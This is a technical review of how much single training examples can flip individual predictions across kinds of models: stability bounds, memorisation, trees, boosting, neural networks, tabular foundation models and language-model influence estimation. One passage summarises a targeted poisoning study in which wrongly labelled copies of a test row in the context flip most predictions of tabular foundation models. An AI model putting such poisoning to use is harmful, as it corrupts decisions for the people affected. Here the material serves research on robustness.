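High average accuracy limits how many predictions can flip, but it does not protect any particular one. Suppose two models each misclassify 5% of 10,000 test cases in a two-class task. If both get the same 500 cases wrong, they agree on every case. If their errors don't overlap, they disagree on 1,000 cases, or 10%.

Many predictions can flip even when accuracy changes little. When Black and Fredrikson trained face-matching models on datasets that differed in one image, 12% of the predictions changed but accuracy moved by less than 2%. Flips from wrong to right must have offset most of the flips from right to wrong.

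The risk to individuals can also vary widely at the same average error of 5%. If every case has a 5% chance of error each time the model is retrained, every case has a flip rate of 0.095. If instead the models are always right on 90% of cases and have a 50% chance of error on each of the rest, the average error is still 5%, but one case in ten has a flip rate of 0.5.

### Average and uniform stability

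*Algorithmic stability* is a bound on how much a learning algorithm's output or loss changes when one training example is removed or replaced. In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) used such bounds to derive an upper limit on the gap between a model's training error and its error on new cases. They defined several versions of stability, some of which bound the average change over test cases, while others bound the change for every case.

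An algorithm has *hypothesis stability* *β*, an average form, if for every position *i* in the training set

E<sub>*S*,*z*</sub> | *L*(*z*, *A*<sub>*S*</sub>) − *L*(*z*, *A*<sub>*S* without *i*</sub>) | ≤ *β*

*A*<sub>*S*</sub> is the model trained on *S*, and E is the average over random training sets *S* and random test cases *z*. With two classes and a loss *L* that is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the left side is the probability that deleting example *i* flips the prediction on a random test case. For a vote among *k* nearest neighbours, this probability is at most *k*/*N*, because the deletion can change the vote only if example *i* was among the *k* nearest.

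With five neighbours and 1,000 training examples, the limit is 0.5%. That is reassuring for the population as a whole, but one person's prediction may still depend on a single neighbour.

*Uniform stability* requires the bound to hold for every training set, every removed example and every test case. This is too strict for predicted classes. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that if the loss only counts errors, *β* must be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the algorithm returns the same classifier for every training set. They therefore also define a version for scores, in which removing one training example changes the score on any input by at most *β*. One removal then cannot flip a case whose margin is larger than *β*, however unusual the case is.

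Nearest-neighbour classifiers are stable on average but not in the uniform, or worst-case, sense. In a five-neighbour classifier, deleting one neighbour from the training set can change the share of positive votes by 0.2, whether the set has a hundred examples or a million.

### From a stability bound to a flip guarantee

Uniform bounds on the score do exist for regularised kernel models. A kernel model scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, and the *kernel* is the function that measures similarity. Linear models are the special case where the similarity is a dot product. Training minimises

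(1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *L*(*z*<sub>i</sub>, *f*) + *λ*‖*f*‖²

Suppose that the loss is convex and changes by at most *σ* when the score changes by one unit, and that no input has a similarity to itself above *κ*². In a linear model, *κ* is the length of the longest input vector. Removing one example then changes the score on any input by at most

*σκ*² / (2*λN*)

This bound has the same three factors as the influence function, each replaced by its worst possible value. The removed example has weight 1/*N* and a gradient of length at most *σκ*. The penalty gives the objective a curvature of at least 2*λ* in every direction, so the minimum moves by at most *σκ*/(2*λN*). Any score then changes by at most *κ* times that distance. Unlike the influence function, the bound is not an approximation.

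The constant in this bound varies between publications. Bousquet and Elisseeff's general theorem includes *σ*² because it bounds the change in loss, not score. For support vector machines, where *σ* is 1, they give the score bound as *κ*²/(2*λN*). Writing the penalty as (*λ*/2)‖*f*‖², as in the derivation of the influence function, removes the 2 from the denominator.

With *σ* = *κ* = 1, *λ* = 0.01 and 10,000 training examples, removing one example can change a score by at most 0.005, so flipping a test case with a margin of 0.2 takes at least 40 removals. Relabelling an example counts as a removal plus an addition, so it can move the score twice as far, and at least 20 relabellings are needed. Unlike a search, this calculation gives a lower bound on the flip-set size, so it works as a simple certificate.

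The calculation assumes that each remaining example keeps its weight of 1/*N*. If retraining averages the loss over the remaining examples instead, the penalty becomes slightly weaker relative to the data. For a support vector machine with these values, the prediction is then guaranteed not to flip after up to 33 removals, down from 39. Bousquet and Elisseeff also leave out the constant term that support vector machines usually add to the score, and describe including it as an open question.

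The guarantee depends heavily on *λ*. If an analyst sets *λ* to 1/*N*, the bound is *κ*²/2 however much data there is. With *κ* = 1, the bound is 0.5, which is too large to rule out a flip in a prediction with a margin of 0.2. Stronger regularisation makes the bound smaller, but it also tends to shrink the scores and therefore the margins.

### Why the bounds say little about large neural networks

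The proof needs a convex objective, which neural networks lack. A more basic obstacle is that large networks usually fit nearly all their training labels. If a network fits every label, switching one training example's label from positive to negative and retraining changes the prediction for that input to negative. A uniform bound has to cover this input too, so it must be large enough to allow a complete change of prediction.

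Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that an algorithm that fits all its training data has no useful uniform stability, although it may still be stable on average. Bousquet and Elisseeff say that their method does not suit algorithms that only minimise training error. These results show that a bound covering every possible input and dataset can't establish that a network's typical prediction is stable, but they don't show that it is fragile.

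### Why some cases depend on a few examples

A prediction can depend on a few training examples because its margin is small or because the test case lies in a sparse region, where each example has a large effect. *On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization* (2023) distinguishes isolated training points, which change a network's parameters a lot, from points in dense clusters, which change them modestly. It measures the change by the size of *H*<sup>−1</sup>*g*<sub>i</sub>, which also appears in the influence function.

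Feldman's long-tail theory explains why an accurate model may need such isolated examples. It treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species, close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common, and a "long tail" of rare ones makes up a substantial share of the data. The learning algorithm is not given their frequencies in advance and may be unable to classify members of a subpopulation unless its training data include one.

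In a training set of *N* examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/*N*, learning the label of its only example raises accuracy on new data by around 1/*N*. If it is far rarer, learning the label adds almost nothing. A single example doesn't show which kind it is, so a learner has to learn the labels of both kinds to get the accuracy gain from the more frequent ones.

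In the simplest version of the model, each subpopulation is a single point and all labels are correct. Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ best achievable error + *τ*<sub>1</sub> × (expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong)

where *τ*<sub>1</sub> is the expected frequency of a point that appears once in the training set. If *α* is the frequency of a randomly chosen point, then

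*τ*<sub>1</sub> = E[*α*²(1 − *α*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>] / E[*α*(1 − *α*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>]

Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 possible points, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and 50,000 training examples. In this example, *τ*<sub>1</sub> is about 0.47/*N*, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest point. About 17% of the training examples appear only once, so ignoring them all would lower accuracy by 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points. With ten classes, lucky guesses would reduce the loss to about 7 points. This is large compared with the best achievable error, which is about 15%.

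Real images almost never repeat exactly, so to extend the result to them, Feldman assumes that a model's prediction on one member of a subpopulation is correlated with its predictions on the others. This seems natural for nearest neighbours, and he proves it for some linear models, but for deep networks he argues only that it is likely. The assumption also explains why a prediction may flip when the only training example from the test case's subpopulation is removed.

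### Feldman and Zhang's test

Feldman defines the *memorisation* of a training example as the probability that the model classifies it correctly when the example is in the training set, minus the probability when it is left out. The average memorisation over examples and training sets equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. A network that gets 100% on its training data and 76% on new data therefore has an average memorisation of about 0.24.

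Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for test cases that depend on memorised examples. They defined the influence of a training example on a test case as the increase in the probability of a correct prediction when that example is included in training. Leave-one-out retraining would have taken millions of runs on a dataset of 50,000 images. Instead, they trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For every training example, about 70% of the networks were trained on it and 30% were not, so they could estimate all the influences from the same networks.

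They then selected pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Dataset | Networks trained | Pairs found | Test images in these pairs | Those with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4,000 | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 4,000 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
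| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 2,000 | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

As the theory predicts, most of these test images depended strongly on only one training image. The digit images, which vary little and have many examples per class, produced very few such pairs.

An influence of 0.15 could mean, for example, that the share of retrained networks with the right answer falls from 70% to 55%. It does not mean that every network changes its answer. The estimates also come from networks trained on only 70% of the data, so some rare images had fewer similar training images than they would in the full set.

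In a further experiment on all of CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang removed every training image that appeared in a pair, at most 1,015 of 50,000, and trained 100 networks with and without them. Average accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, but on the 888 test images in the pairs it fell from 72% to 45%. These images accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost, so accuracy on the other 9,112 barely changed. Some predictions on those other images may still have flipped, because changes from correct to wrong and from wrong to correct cancel out in the average.

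Part of the effect comes from how people collected the photographs. Influences above 0.4 nearly always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar photographs taken separately.

Feldman and Zhang also tried retraining only the last layer of a CIFAR-100 network, which was 720 times faster than retraining the whole network. But they then found only 38 training images with a memorisation score of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained every layer, so the faster method misses most of the memorisation.

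### Later support and objections

*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) extends the evidence to networks that learn from images without labels. Removing the most memorised images from their training data reduced accuracy on later tasks more than removing the same number of randomly chosen images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

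The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear whether the theory's results carry over to more typical datasets, and warns that memorisation may do harm when many labels are wrong. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues argue in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that it can also do harm when a network relies on a misleading pattern that fits most of the training data, such as a typical background, and memorises the exceptions. The network then has no training errors left to push it towards the real pattern, so it does poorly on new exceptions.

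*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) disputes Feldman and Zhang's measure of memorisation. It measures memorisation by how well a network can predict random labels attached to its training images, and finds no correlation with their scores on CIFAR-100. It argues that their score measures generalisation, since it depends on whether a network can classify an image it has not seen. This is a fair objection to the claim that good generalisation requires memorisation in every sense of the word. It does not change the result of the removal experiment, because accuracy on the 888 test images fell whether or not the cause is called memorisation.

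### When sensitivity is not a defect

If the theory is right, making a model less sensitive to single examples can make it worse on rare cases. Research on *differential privacy*, a training method that formally limits the effect of any one example, provides some evidence. Feldman cites an experiment on photographs of house numbers in which accuracy was 92.8% with ordinary training and 82.7% with private training. He also cites research showing that private training reduces accuracy more for groups with less data.

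Suppose a training set contains one photograph of a bird seen from below, and a model cannot recognise a similar test photograph without it. A model that did not learn from the training photograph would have a lower flip rate on the test case, but only because it would nearly always be wrong. Collecting more photographs from that angle would make the prediction both accurate and harder to flip.

This defence works only when the decisive training example resembles the test case and has the right label. It doesn't apply to the self-employed woman in Black and Fredrikson's census experiment, whose predicted income changed after they removed a man with no apparent connection to her from the training data.

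## How does sensitivity differ between kinds of model?

A model's design determines which training examples can affect a given test case. When Black and Fredrikson removed one man from a neural network's training data, its income prediction for a self-employed woman changed, even though he had little in common with her. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, removing him could have changed her prediction only if he had been among the few people most similar to her.

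### Nearest neighbours

Removing an example from outside a test case's *k* nearest neighbours doesn't change its prediction if the measure of distance stays fixed. But analysts often rescale each feature by its range in the training set, so that income in dollars does not outweigh age in years. Suppose one person earns $1,000,000 and everyone else earns less than $100,000. Removing that person makes differences in income count about ten times as much as before, so a test case may get new neighbours even if it was very different from the removed person.

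More data does not weaken a neighbour's vote unless the analyst also raises *k*, at the price of including less similar neighbours.

### Linear and logistic models

A linear model has one set of parameters for all inputs, and every training example helps determine them. An example can therefore affect predictions for distant inputs, especially if it has high leverage, like the point at *x* = 4 that determined the predicted class of a test case at *x* = 1.

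In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested several kinds of model with the same changes to the training data, using 30 datasets with two classes and numerical features. In each test, Alparslan replaced one to five randomly chosen training rows, out of at most 2,400, with exact copies of the test case, each given the wrong label. The copies almost always flipped a random forest's prediction but hardly ever flipped a logistic regression's.

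A rough calculation shows why logistic regression predictions are hard to flip. With 20 features, an intercept and 2,400 rows, the average leverage is 21/2,400, or about 0.009. Suppose the model gives a test case's correct class a probability of 80%. If the case has average leverage, adding a wrongly labelled copy of it to the training data shifts the log-odds by about 0.04, but a flip requires a shift of 1.39. Even five copies would fall far short. A test case with very unusual features, or one very close to the threshold, could still flip.

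More data weakens each example further, because the average leverage falls if the number of features stays the same.

### Support vector machines

In a linear support vector machine, many training examples have no effect at all on the fitted model. If the label *y* is +1 or −1 and the score is *s*, the loss on an example is

max(0, 1 − *ys*)

An example on the correct side of the boundary with *ys* above 1 has zero loss, and small changes in the parameters leave it at zero. Removing the example therefore doesn't change the solution, provided the balance between the penalty and the remaining losses stays the same. The examples that do determine the boundary are called *support vectors*.

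Suppose there are negative examples at 1 and 2 and positive ones at 4 and 7. The version of the method that allows no training errors puts the boundary at 3, halfway between the closest opposite examples, so it classifies a test case at 3.5 as positive. Removing the example at 1 or 7 leaves the boundary where it is. Removing the one at 4 moves the boundary to 4.5, halfway between 2 and 7, and the prediction for the test case flips to negative.

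Every flip set for removal must therefore contain at least one support vector, so an analyst testing single removals can skip the other examples. Relabelling, however, can turn one of those examples into a support vector, as happens if the example at 7 becomes negative and so lies on the wrong side of the boundary.

When the classes overlap, more data brings more support vectors, because every misclassified training example is one. If 10% of the examples are misclassified, at least 10% are support vectors, however large the training set. But Bousquet and Elisseeff derived a stability bound on the effect of each one, and this bound shrinks as 1/*N* if the penalty is fixed.

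### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests to its features. To build the tree, the learning algorithm picks the test that best separates the classes, splits the training examples by their results, and repeats the process within each group. It uses only the best test at each split, even if another is almost as good, so a tiny change in the data can change which test it picks.

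Suppose a lender has records of eight borrowers and trains a tree that asks only one question:

| Borrower | Steady job | Savings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Yes | Yes | Repaid |
| 5 | Yes | No | Defaulted |
| 6 | No | Yes | Defaulted |
| 7 and 8 | No | No | Defaulted |

Splitting by job misplaces only borrower 5, and splitting by savings misplaces only borrower 6. The two splits are equally good by the usual measures. If the software breaks the tie by using the first column, a new applicant with a steady job and no savings gets the prediction "repay", because four of the five borrowers with jobs repaid.

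Removing borrower 5 leaves the prediction unchanged, because the split by job then makes no errors. Removing borrower 6 instead means the split by savings makes no errors, so it replaces the split by job. All three remaining borrowers without savings defaulted, so the prediction flips to "default". Predictions for applicants with savings and no job flip the other way. If the software had broken ties in favor of savings, removing borrower 5 would have caused the flips.

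Borrower 6 had savings but no job, the opposite of the new applicant. Borrower 6 also defaulted, yet removing that record makes the model predict that the applicant will default. In a vote among nearest neighbours with a fixed distance, removing such a dissimilar borrower could not change the prediction, and removing a defaulter could not change it to default.

In a larger tree, replacing the first question sends different examples down each branch, so every later question may change too. *Example-Based Explanations for Random Forests Using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2024) describes HedgeCut, a system that must handle this problem when it deletes people's data from a trained model. HedgeCut distinguishes robust splits, which a small number of deletions should not change, from non-robust ones. For non-robust splits, it stores alternative subtrees in advance and switches between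 them when necessary.

More data makes ties between questions less likely near the top of a tree. If two questions are equally good in the population and 200 training examples are misplaced by exactly one of them, the chance that they make the same number of errors is about 6%. With 20,000 such examples, it is about 0.6%. If one question is better in the population, the chance falls much faster as the data grows. But deep trees keep splitting until few examples remain in each group, so even in a tree trained on a million examples, a choice near the bottom can depend on just eight of them.

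### Random forests

A random forest trains many trees, each on a separate bootstrap sample, and combines their predictions by vote. It usually also limits each split to a random subset of the features. The trees therefore differ in which split they use when several are almost equally good, and removing one training example changes only some of their votes.

Suppose the lender has 100 copies of each of the eight records, so that the two questions still tie. In a single tree, removing one copy of borrower 6's record changes which question the tree uses, and the estimated probability that the new applicant will repay falls from 0.8 to 0. In a large forest whose trees can all use both questions, the share of trees that vote "repay" falls only from about 51% to 49%.

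The majority still flips because the example starts from an exact tie. In most forests, the vote on a given test case would not be this close, and a shift of three percentage points would not change the prediction. In a single tree, a close choice anywhere on the test case's path can flip the prediction, even if the score is far from the threshold.

Some evidence suggests that averaging makes predictions steadier. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) compared a standard model, a model trained to be stable, and an ensemble, which combines several models. On one simulated and three clinical datasets, the ensemble had the most stable predictions for individuals and performed well overall. The paper did not directly compare forests with single trees.

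However, averaging does not help when most of the trees are trained on the same decisive example. This probably explains why Alparslan's wrongly labelled copies were so effective against random forests. Software often grows each tree until all the examples in each leaf (a final group) have the same label. An exact copy of the test case always lands in the same leaf as the test case, so every tree trained on the copy predicts its wrong label. About 63% of bootstrap draws include any given example, so these trees form a majority and win the vote. Shallower trees put more examples in each leaf, which fits Riley and Collins's finding that limiting the depth of a forest made its predictions much steadier.

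### Boosted trees

Gradient-boosted trees don't vote independently. The learning algorithm builds them one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Every tree adds a number to the score, which depends on the leaf that the input reaches. The usual formula for this number is *ηθ*, with

*θ* = −Σ*g*<sub>j</sub> / (Σ*h*<sub>j</sub> + *λ*)

The sums run over the training examples in the leaf. For each one, *g*<sub>j</sub> is the slope of its loss with respect to its current score, and *h*<sub>j</sub> is the curvature. The constant *λ* limits the size of the correction, and the learning rate *η* scales it down.

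In gradient-boosted trees, removing a training example changes the value of its leaf in the first tree. This changes the scores of all the other examples in that leaf, and therefore the gradients that the second tree fits. These examples may be in several different leaves of the second tree, so the change spreads further. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, call this the cascade effect. A training example can therefore affect a test case with which it never shares a leaf.

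Ordinary influence functions don't apply to trees, because the choice of a split does not vary smoothly with the weight of a training example. In *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018), Sharchilev and colleagues give two methods that keep the splits fixed. LeafRefit removes an example and recalculates the leaf values, and LeafInfluence approximates that calculation with derivatives.

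Brophy and colleagues added a much faster method, BoostIn, which ignores the cascade. It considers only the trees in which training example *i* and the test case share a leaf. In each of these, it estimates that removing the example changes the test score by

*η*(*g*<sub>i</sub> + *h*<sub>i</sub>*θ*) / (Σ*h*<sub>j</sub> + *λ*)

It then multiplies each change by the slope of the test case's loss at that stage and adds up the results. If the slopes and curvatures are held fixed, the exact change in a leaf has the same numerator, but its denominator excludes the removed example's *h*<sub>i</sub>. The estimate is therefore slightly too small, for much the same reason that influence functions underestimate the effect of a removal in least squares.

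Brophy and colleagues tested these methods on 22 datasets with four widely used boosting programs. For each of 100 random test cases, they removed the 0.1% to 2% of training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured the rise in the test case's loss. They ran the comparison that included the slow methods on 13 of the smaller datasets. In that comparison, LeafRefit ranked best, with BoostIn and LeafInfluence close behind. BoostIn was more than 10,000 times as fast as LeafInfluence, which took longer than retraining the model. LeafRefit also did best when they relabelled examples instead of removing them.

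Ranking training examples by leave-one-out retraining worked little better than choosing them at random. Removing the top-ranked example raised the loss more than removing any other method's first choice, as expected, because retraining had measured that effect directly. But removing the top two examples raised the loss less, on average, than removing only the first.

Brophy and colleagues traced this to changes in the splits. They found that after a single removal, many training examples shared a leaf with the test case in a different number of trees than before. The most influential single removals often replace a split, and a further removal can undo the replacement. In the lender's original eight records, removing borrower 6 flips the prediction, but removing borrower 5 as well restores the tie and the old prediction. When the researchers remeasured all the effects after each removal,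 every method improved, but leave-one-out retraining still fell behind LeafRefit and BoostIn for larger groups.

A method that keeps the splits fixed ignores these accidents and finds examples that support the prediction more consistently. This helps when searching for a larger flip set, but it can miss a flip caused by a single removal. For the tree with eight borrowers, LeafRefit would estimate that removing borrower 6 has no effect on the new applicant, because the two are in different leaves, and only retraining would reveal the flip. Brophy and colleagues measured changes in loss, so their results don't show how many predictions would flip.

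In Alparslan's experiments, copies of the test case flipped predictions less often in CatBoost, one of the four boosting programs, than in a random forest, but far more often than in a logistic regression. A boosted tree spreads each correction over a whole leaf and scales it down, so a single copy rarely determines the score as directly as it does in a forest of fully grown trees.

### Neural networks

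A neural network, like a linear model, uses one set of parameters for all inputs. But its decision boundary can bend in many places, and training can reach many different solutions. Removing a training example may therefore change predictions for inputs far from that example while predictions for nearby inputs stay the same.

Black and Fredrikson show this for a small network trained on points in a plane. When they removed one point, the boundary near it hardly moved, but it shifted in distant regions and flipped the prediction for another point. The points had random labels, which forces a network to memorise and probably exaggerates the effect. They found similar behaviour in real data, where a face-matching network judged that photographs of two different people showed the same person, with a score of 0.84. When they left a third person out of the training data, the score fell to 0.07.

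Training can also amplify very small differences. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained an image network on CIFAR-10, made two copies at some point during training, and slightly altered the parameters of one. Both copies then finished training on the same batches, with no other randomness. To see whether the copies had reached different solutions, the researchers measured the training loss along a straight line between the two sets of final parameters. A hump in the loss means the two solutions lie in separate low-loss regions.

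At the start of training, changing a single parameter was enough to produce such a hump. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the initial parameters, had a visible effect. Larger batches, a slower increase in the learning rate at the start, and wide, shallow networks all made training steadier, but no tested combination removed the early sensitivity.

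One of the alterations amounted to an extra training step on a random batch, scaled to the desired size, so a small change in the training data could plausibly set off the same divergence. In a run of 200 passes through the data, the first 0.5% is one complete pass, so every example can affect training during its most sensitive period.

Still, Kwok and colleagues changed parameters rather than training data, and they did not count how many predictions flipped. Two networks in separate low-loss regions can agree on nearly every test case. When Kostrzewa and Zięba deleted up to 10% of the training examples and started from the same initial parameters, only about 2% of predictions changed. Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially during training, so Schioppa and colleagues' exponential bound may be far too loose in practice.

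Networks pre-trained on another task were far less sensitive when trained further. But on some tasks, the language model BERT became more sensitive after the longest pre-training.

Some of the difference between networks and logistic regression comes from flexibility alone. In the simulation in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, adding squares and products of the variables to a logistic regression raised its number of parameters from 6 to 21. With 500 training cases, the spread of its predictions near the threshold rose from 0.26 to 0.41. A one-layer network with 281 parameters had a spread of 0.39. All three models had similar accuracy. Both logistic regressions have a single best solution, so the extra spread must come from the larger one's greater ability to fit accidents of the sample. The simulated data came from a simple logistic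 model, which gave the six-parameter version an advantage.

More data makes networks trained on different samples agree more closely. However, Black and Fredrikson found no consistent relationship between dataset size and the instability caused by removing a single example.

### Tabular foundation models

A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network that takes a whole training set as input. Its developers first train it, mostly on large numbers of artificial tables. A user then gives it a table of labelled rows, called the *context*, together with an unlabelled row, and it predicts the missing label in one pass. Its parameters don't change, so "retraining" on altered data means running it again with a different context.

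Alparslan tested two such models, TabICL and TabPFN, on test cases they had classified correctly. Replacing one row of the context with a wrongly labelled copy of the test case flipped 53% of TabICL's predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies flipped nearly all the predictions. Copies with the correct label flipped almost none, so the wrong label caused the flips. Performance on other test cases hardly changed.

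TabPFN's last step is a weighted vote among the labelled rows, with more weight going to rows whose internal representations are similar to the test case's. The wrongly labelled copy gets weight itself and also increases the weight of genuine rows with the same label. In TabICL, the copy turns the test case's internal representation towards the average for the wrong class. Both effects resemble a nearest-neighbour vote, except that changing one row can also change which other rows count as similar.

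Alparslan argues that the models' predictions are reasonable given the falsified evidence. An exact match with a known label would usually be the best evidence available, and a model that ignored such matches would also fail to learn from genuine ones. Most of the test cases whose predictions did not flip after five copies were added had a correctly labelled duplicate in the original context.

Removing an ordinary row seems to have much less effect. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) found that removing one row from a context of 4,096 changed the internal representations by about 0.5% of their size, and by less in larger contexts. The study did not count flips, and a small average change does not rule out a large effect on one test case. Checking the exact effect of a removal is easier than for most models, because it requires only another pass through the model, with no training.

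Estimates that avoid even these passes are less reliable. Benihaddadene and colleagues fitted a linear model to the internal representations and applied an influence function to it. For TabICL, scoring each row by its effect on itself gave a rank correlation of 0.67 with the measured effects of removal. The correlation fell to 0.33 when they scored each row by its effect on other cases, which is more relevant to finding flips.

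Such checks should also keep the rows in the same order. TabPFN is designed to ignore the order of rows and columns, but *Robustness is Important* (2025) found that its predictions still depend somewhat on it, although repeating the same input gives the same predictions.

### Which comparisons are fair

Miller and Blume's simulation gives the fairest comparison between logistic regression and neural networks, because the models had similar accuracy, the same sample sizes and the same kind of change to the training data. Alparslan used the same data and the same change for every model but did not match the models' accuracy. Alparslan also selected datasets on which both tabular foundation models did well and counted only test cases that each model had classified correctly, so the models were not all tested on the same cases.

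Flip-set sizes from different studies are harder to compare. Ilyas and colleagues typically flipped a network's prediction by removing a smaller share of the training set than Yang and colleagues removed for logistic regression. But the studies used different data, search methods and kinds of average, so this difference does not show that networks are more fragile.

In the table, "copies" are Alparslan's wrongly labelled copies of the test case, and "spread" refers to cases near the threshold in Miller and Blume's simulation. Entries marked "expected" are inferred from how the model works, not measured.

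| Kind of model | How one example affects a prediction | Measured sensitivity | Effect of more data | Was the comparison matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Votes on nearby cases only | No comparable measurement | Expected: each example affects a smaller share of cases, but one vote counts as much unless *k* grows | No comparison |
| Logistic regression | Shifts the shared parameters slightly, or more with high leverage | Spread of 0.26 with 500 cases; copies flip hardly any predictions | Spread falls to 0.08 with 5,000 cases | Spread: yes, with neural networks. Copies: not for accuracy |
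| Support vector machine | Holds the boundary in place, if it is a support vector | No comparable measurement | Expected: each example has less effect if the penalty is fixed | No comparison |
| Single decision tree | Can replace a split and everything below it | No comparable measurement | Expected: fewer ties near the top, but small groups remain near the bottom | No comparison |
| Random forest | Changes some of the trees' votes | Copies flip almost all predictions | Expected: a copy keeps its effect if the trees are fully grown | Not for accuracy |
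| Boosted trees | Changes a leaf, then the trees that follow | Copies flip about as many predictions as with tabular foundation models | Expected: steadier splits near the top, but small leaves stay sensitive | Not for accuracy |
| Neural network (two layers) | Shifts the shared parameters, and training may amplify the change | Spread of 0.49 with 500 cases | Spread falls to 0.15 with 5,000 cases; no consistent effect on single removals | Spread: yes, with logistic regression. Single removals: no |
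| Tabular foundation model | Gets weight as a similar row and changes how the model represents other rows | One copy flips 53% (TabICL) or 65% (TabPFN) of correct predictions | Removing one row changes the representations less; no measurement of flips | Not for accuracy |

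## How sensitive are language models to a few training examples?

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, and writes by picking one token after another. It has no fixed list of classes, so a flip needs a new definition. One option is to ask the same question before and after the change in training data and check whether the answer differs. Another is to compare two given continuations, *a* and *b*, of the same prompt *x*. The margin is then

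log *P*(*a* | *x*) − log *P*(*b* | *x*)

and the preference flips when the margin changes sign. Each term is a sum over tokens, so small changes can add up. A shift of 0.04 per token hardly matters for a one-word answer, but over 50 tokens it comes to 2.

Free text is harder to compare because one changed word near the start can alter the wording of everything after it without changing the meaning. Chatbots also usually pick tokens partly at random, so one model may give two different answers to the same question. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking for one-word or multiple-choice answers and taking the model's most probable answer.

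Examples can affect a language model at three stages. Developers first *pretrain* it on a huge collection of text, then *fine-tune* it on a much smaller set, such as instructions paired with good responses. Users can also put examples in the prompt, which doesn't change the model's parameters.

### Retraining without a chosen text

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured how a single text affects the pretraining of a small model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They trained 32 copies from scratch, four for each of eight seeds. The four copies with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536, when three of them each received a different text in one row of a 256-row batch. One text contained a passage about a real but obscure person, another a similar passage about an invented person, and the third random characters.

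Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a passage predicted it slightly better than those that had not. For the invented person, the average log-probability per token was 0.039 higher, which makes each token about 4% more probable and the whole 194-token passage nearly 2,000 times more probable. For the real person, the difference was 0.044 per token.

By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either difference. This is good evidence that the effect faded for the invented person, because the experiment could have detected a difference of 0.025. For the real person, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was 0.079, larger than the original effect, so the effect may have persisted.

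The distance between final models trained with and without the inserted texts reached 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. But the hump in the loss between them was only 3% as high as the hump between models with different seeds, so they stayed in much the same low-loss region. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that networks are most sensitive at the very start of training. Speck and Shepard did not count flips because they did not test the models with questions.

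Each of their runs used 2.5 billion tokens. OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about eight times as many parameters, was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, so retraining it to test a single change to the data would take on the order of 10,000 times as much computation as one of those runs.

Repeating only the last part of training takes less compute than repeating all of it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) starts from a saved version of OLMo 2 1B and repeats the final 50 billion tokens, about 1% of the total. The data and their order match the official run except for some inserted documents, one chosen by coin flip from each matched pair. This design can only measure the effect of documents that appear late in training, when the effect has little time to fade.

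Researchers can also save compute by putting several pretraining experiments into a single run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reproduces the results of five earlier studies this way. The method works as long as the texts inserted for one experiment don't affect the results of another.

### Influence estimates for large models

Most research on large models has relied on estimates instead. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, using EK-FAC, a method that approximates the Hessian one layer at a time. They found that a text's estimated influence fell to almost zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order. The same year, Berglund and colleagues found a matching failure in actual training, where models fine-tuned on "A is B" often failed to learn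 "B is A". The estimates had therefore captured a real pattern in how models learn, but a general pattern does not show which documents would flip a particular answer.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence estimates performed poorly on most of their tasks. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian, fine-tuning that may stop before it converges, and the fact that parameters can change without a matching change in behaviour. In Speck and Shepard's models, for example, the parameters moved a long way with little effect on the loss.

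Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested methods for tracing a model's answers to the training documents that caused them. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each answer. When only one document stated each fact, a method called TRAK ranked that document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact, fewer than 10% of them were in TRAK's top 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%, while a simple keyword search did well in both cases.

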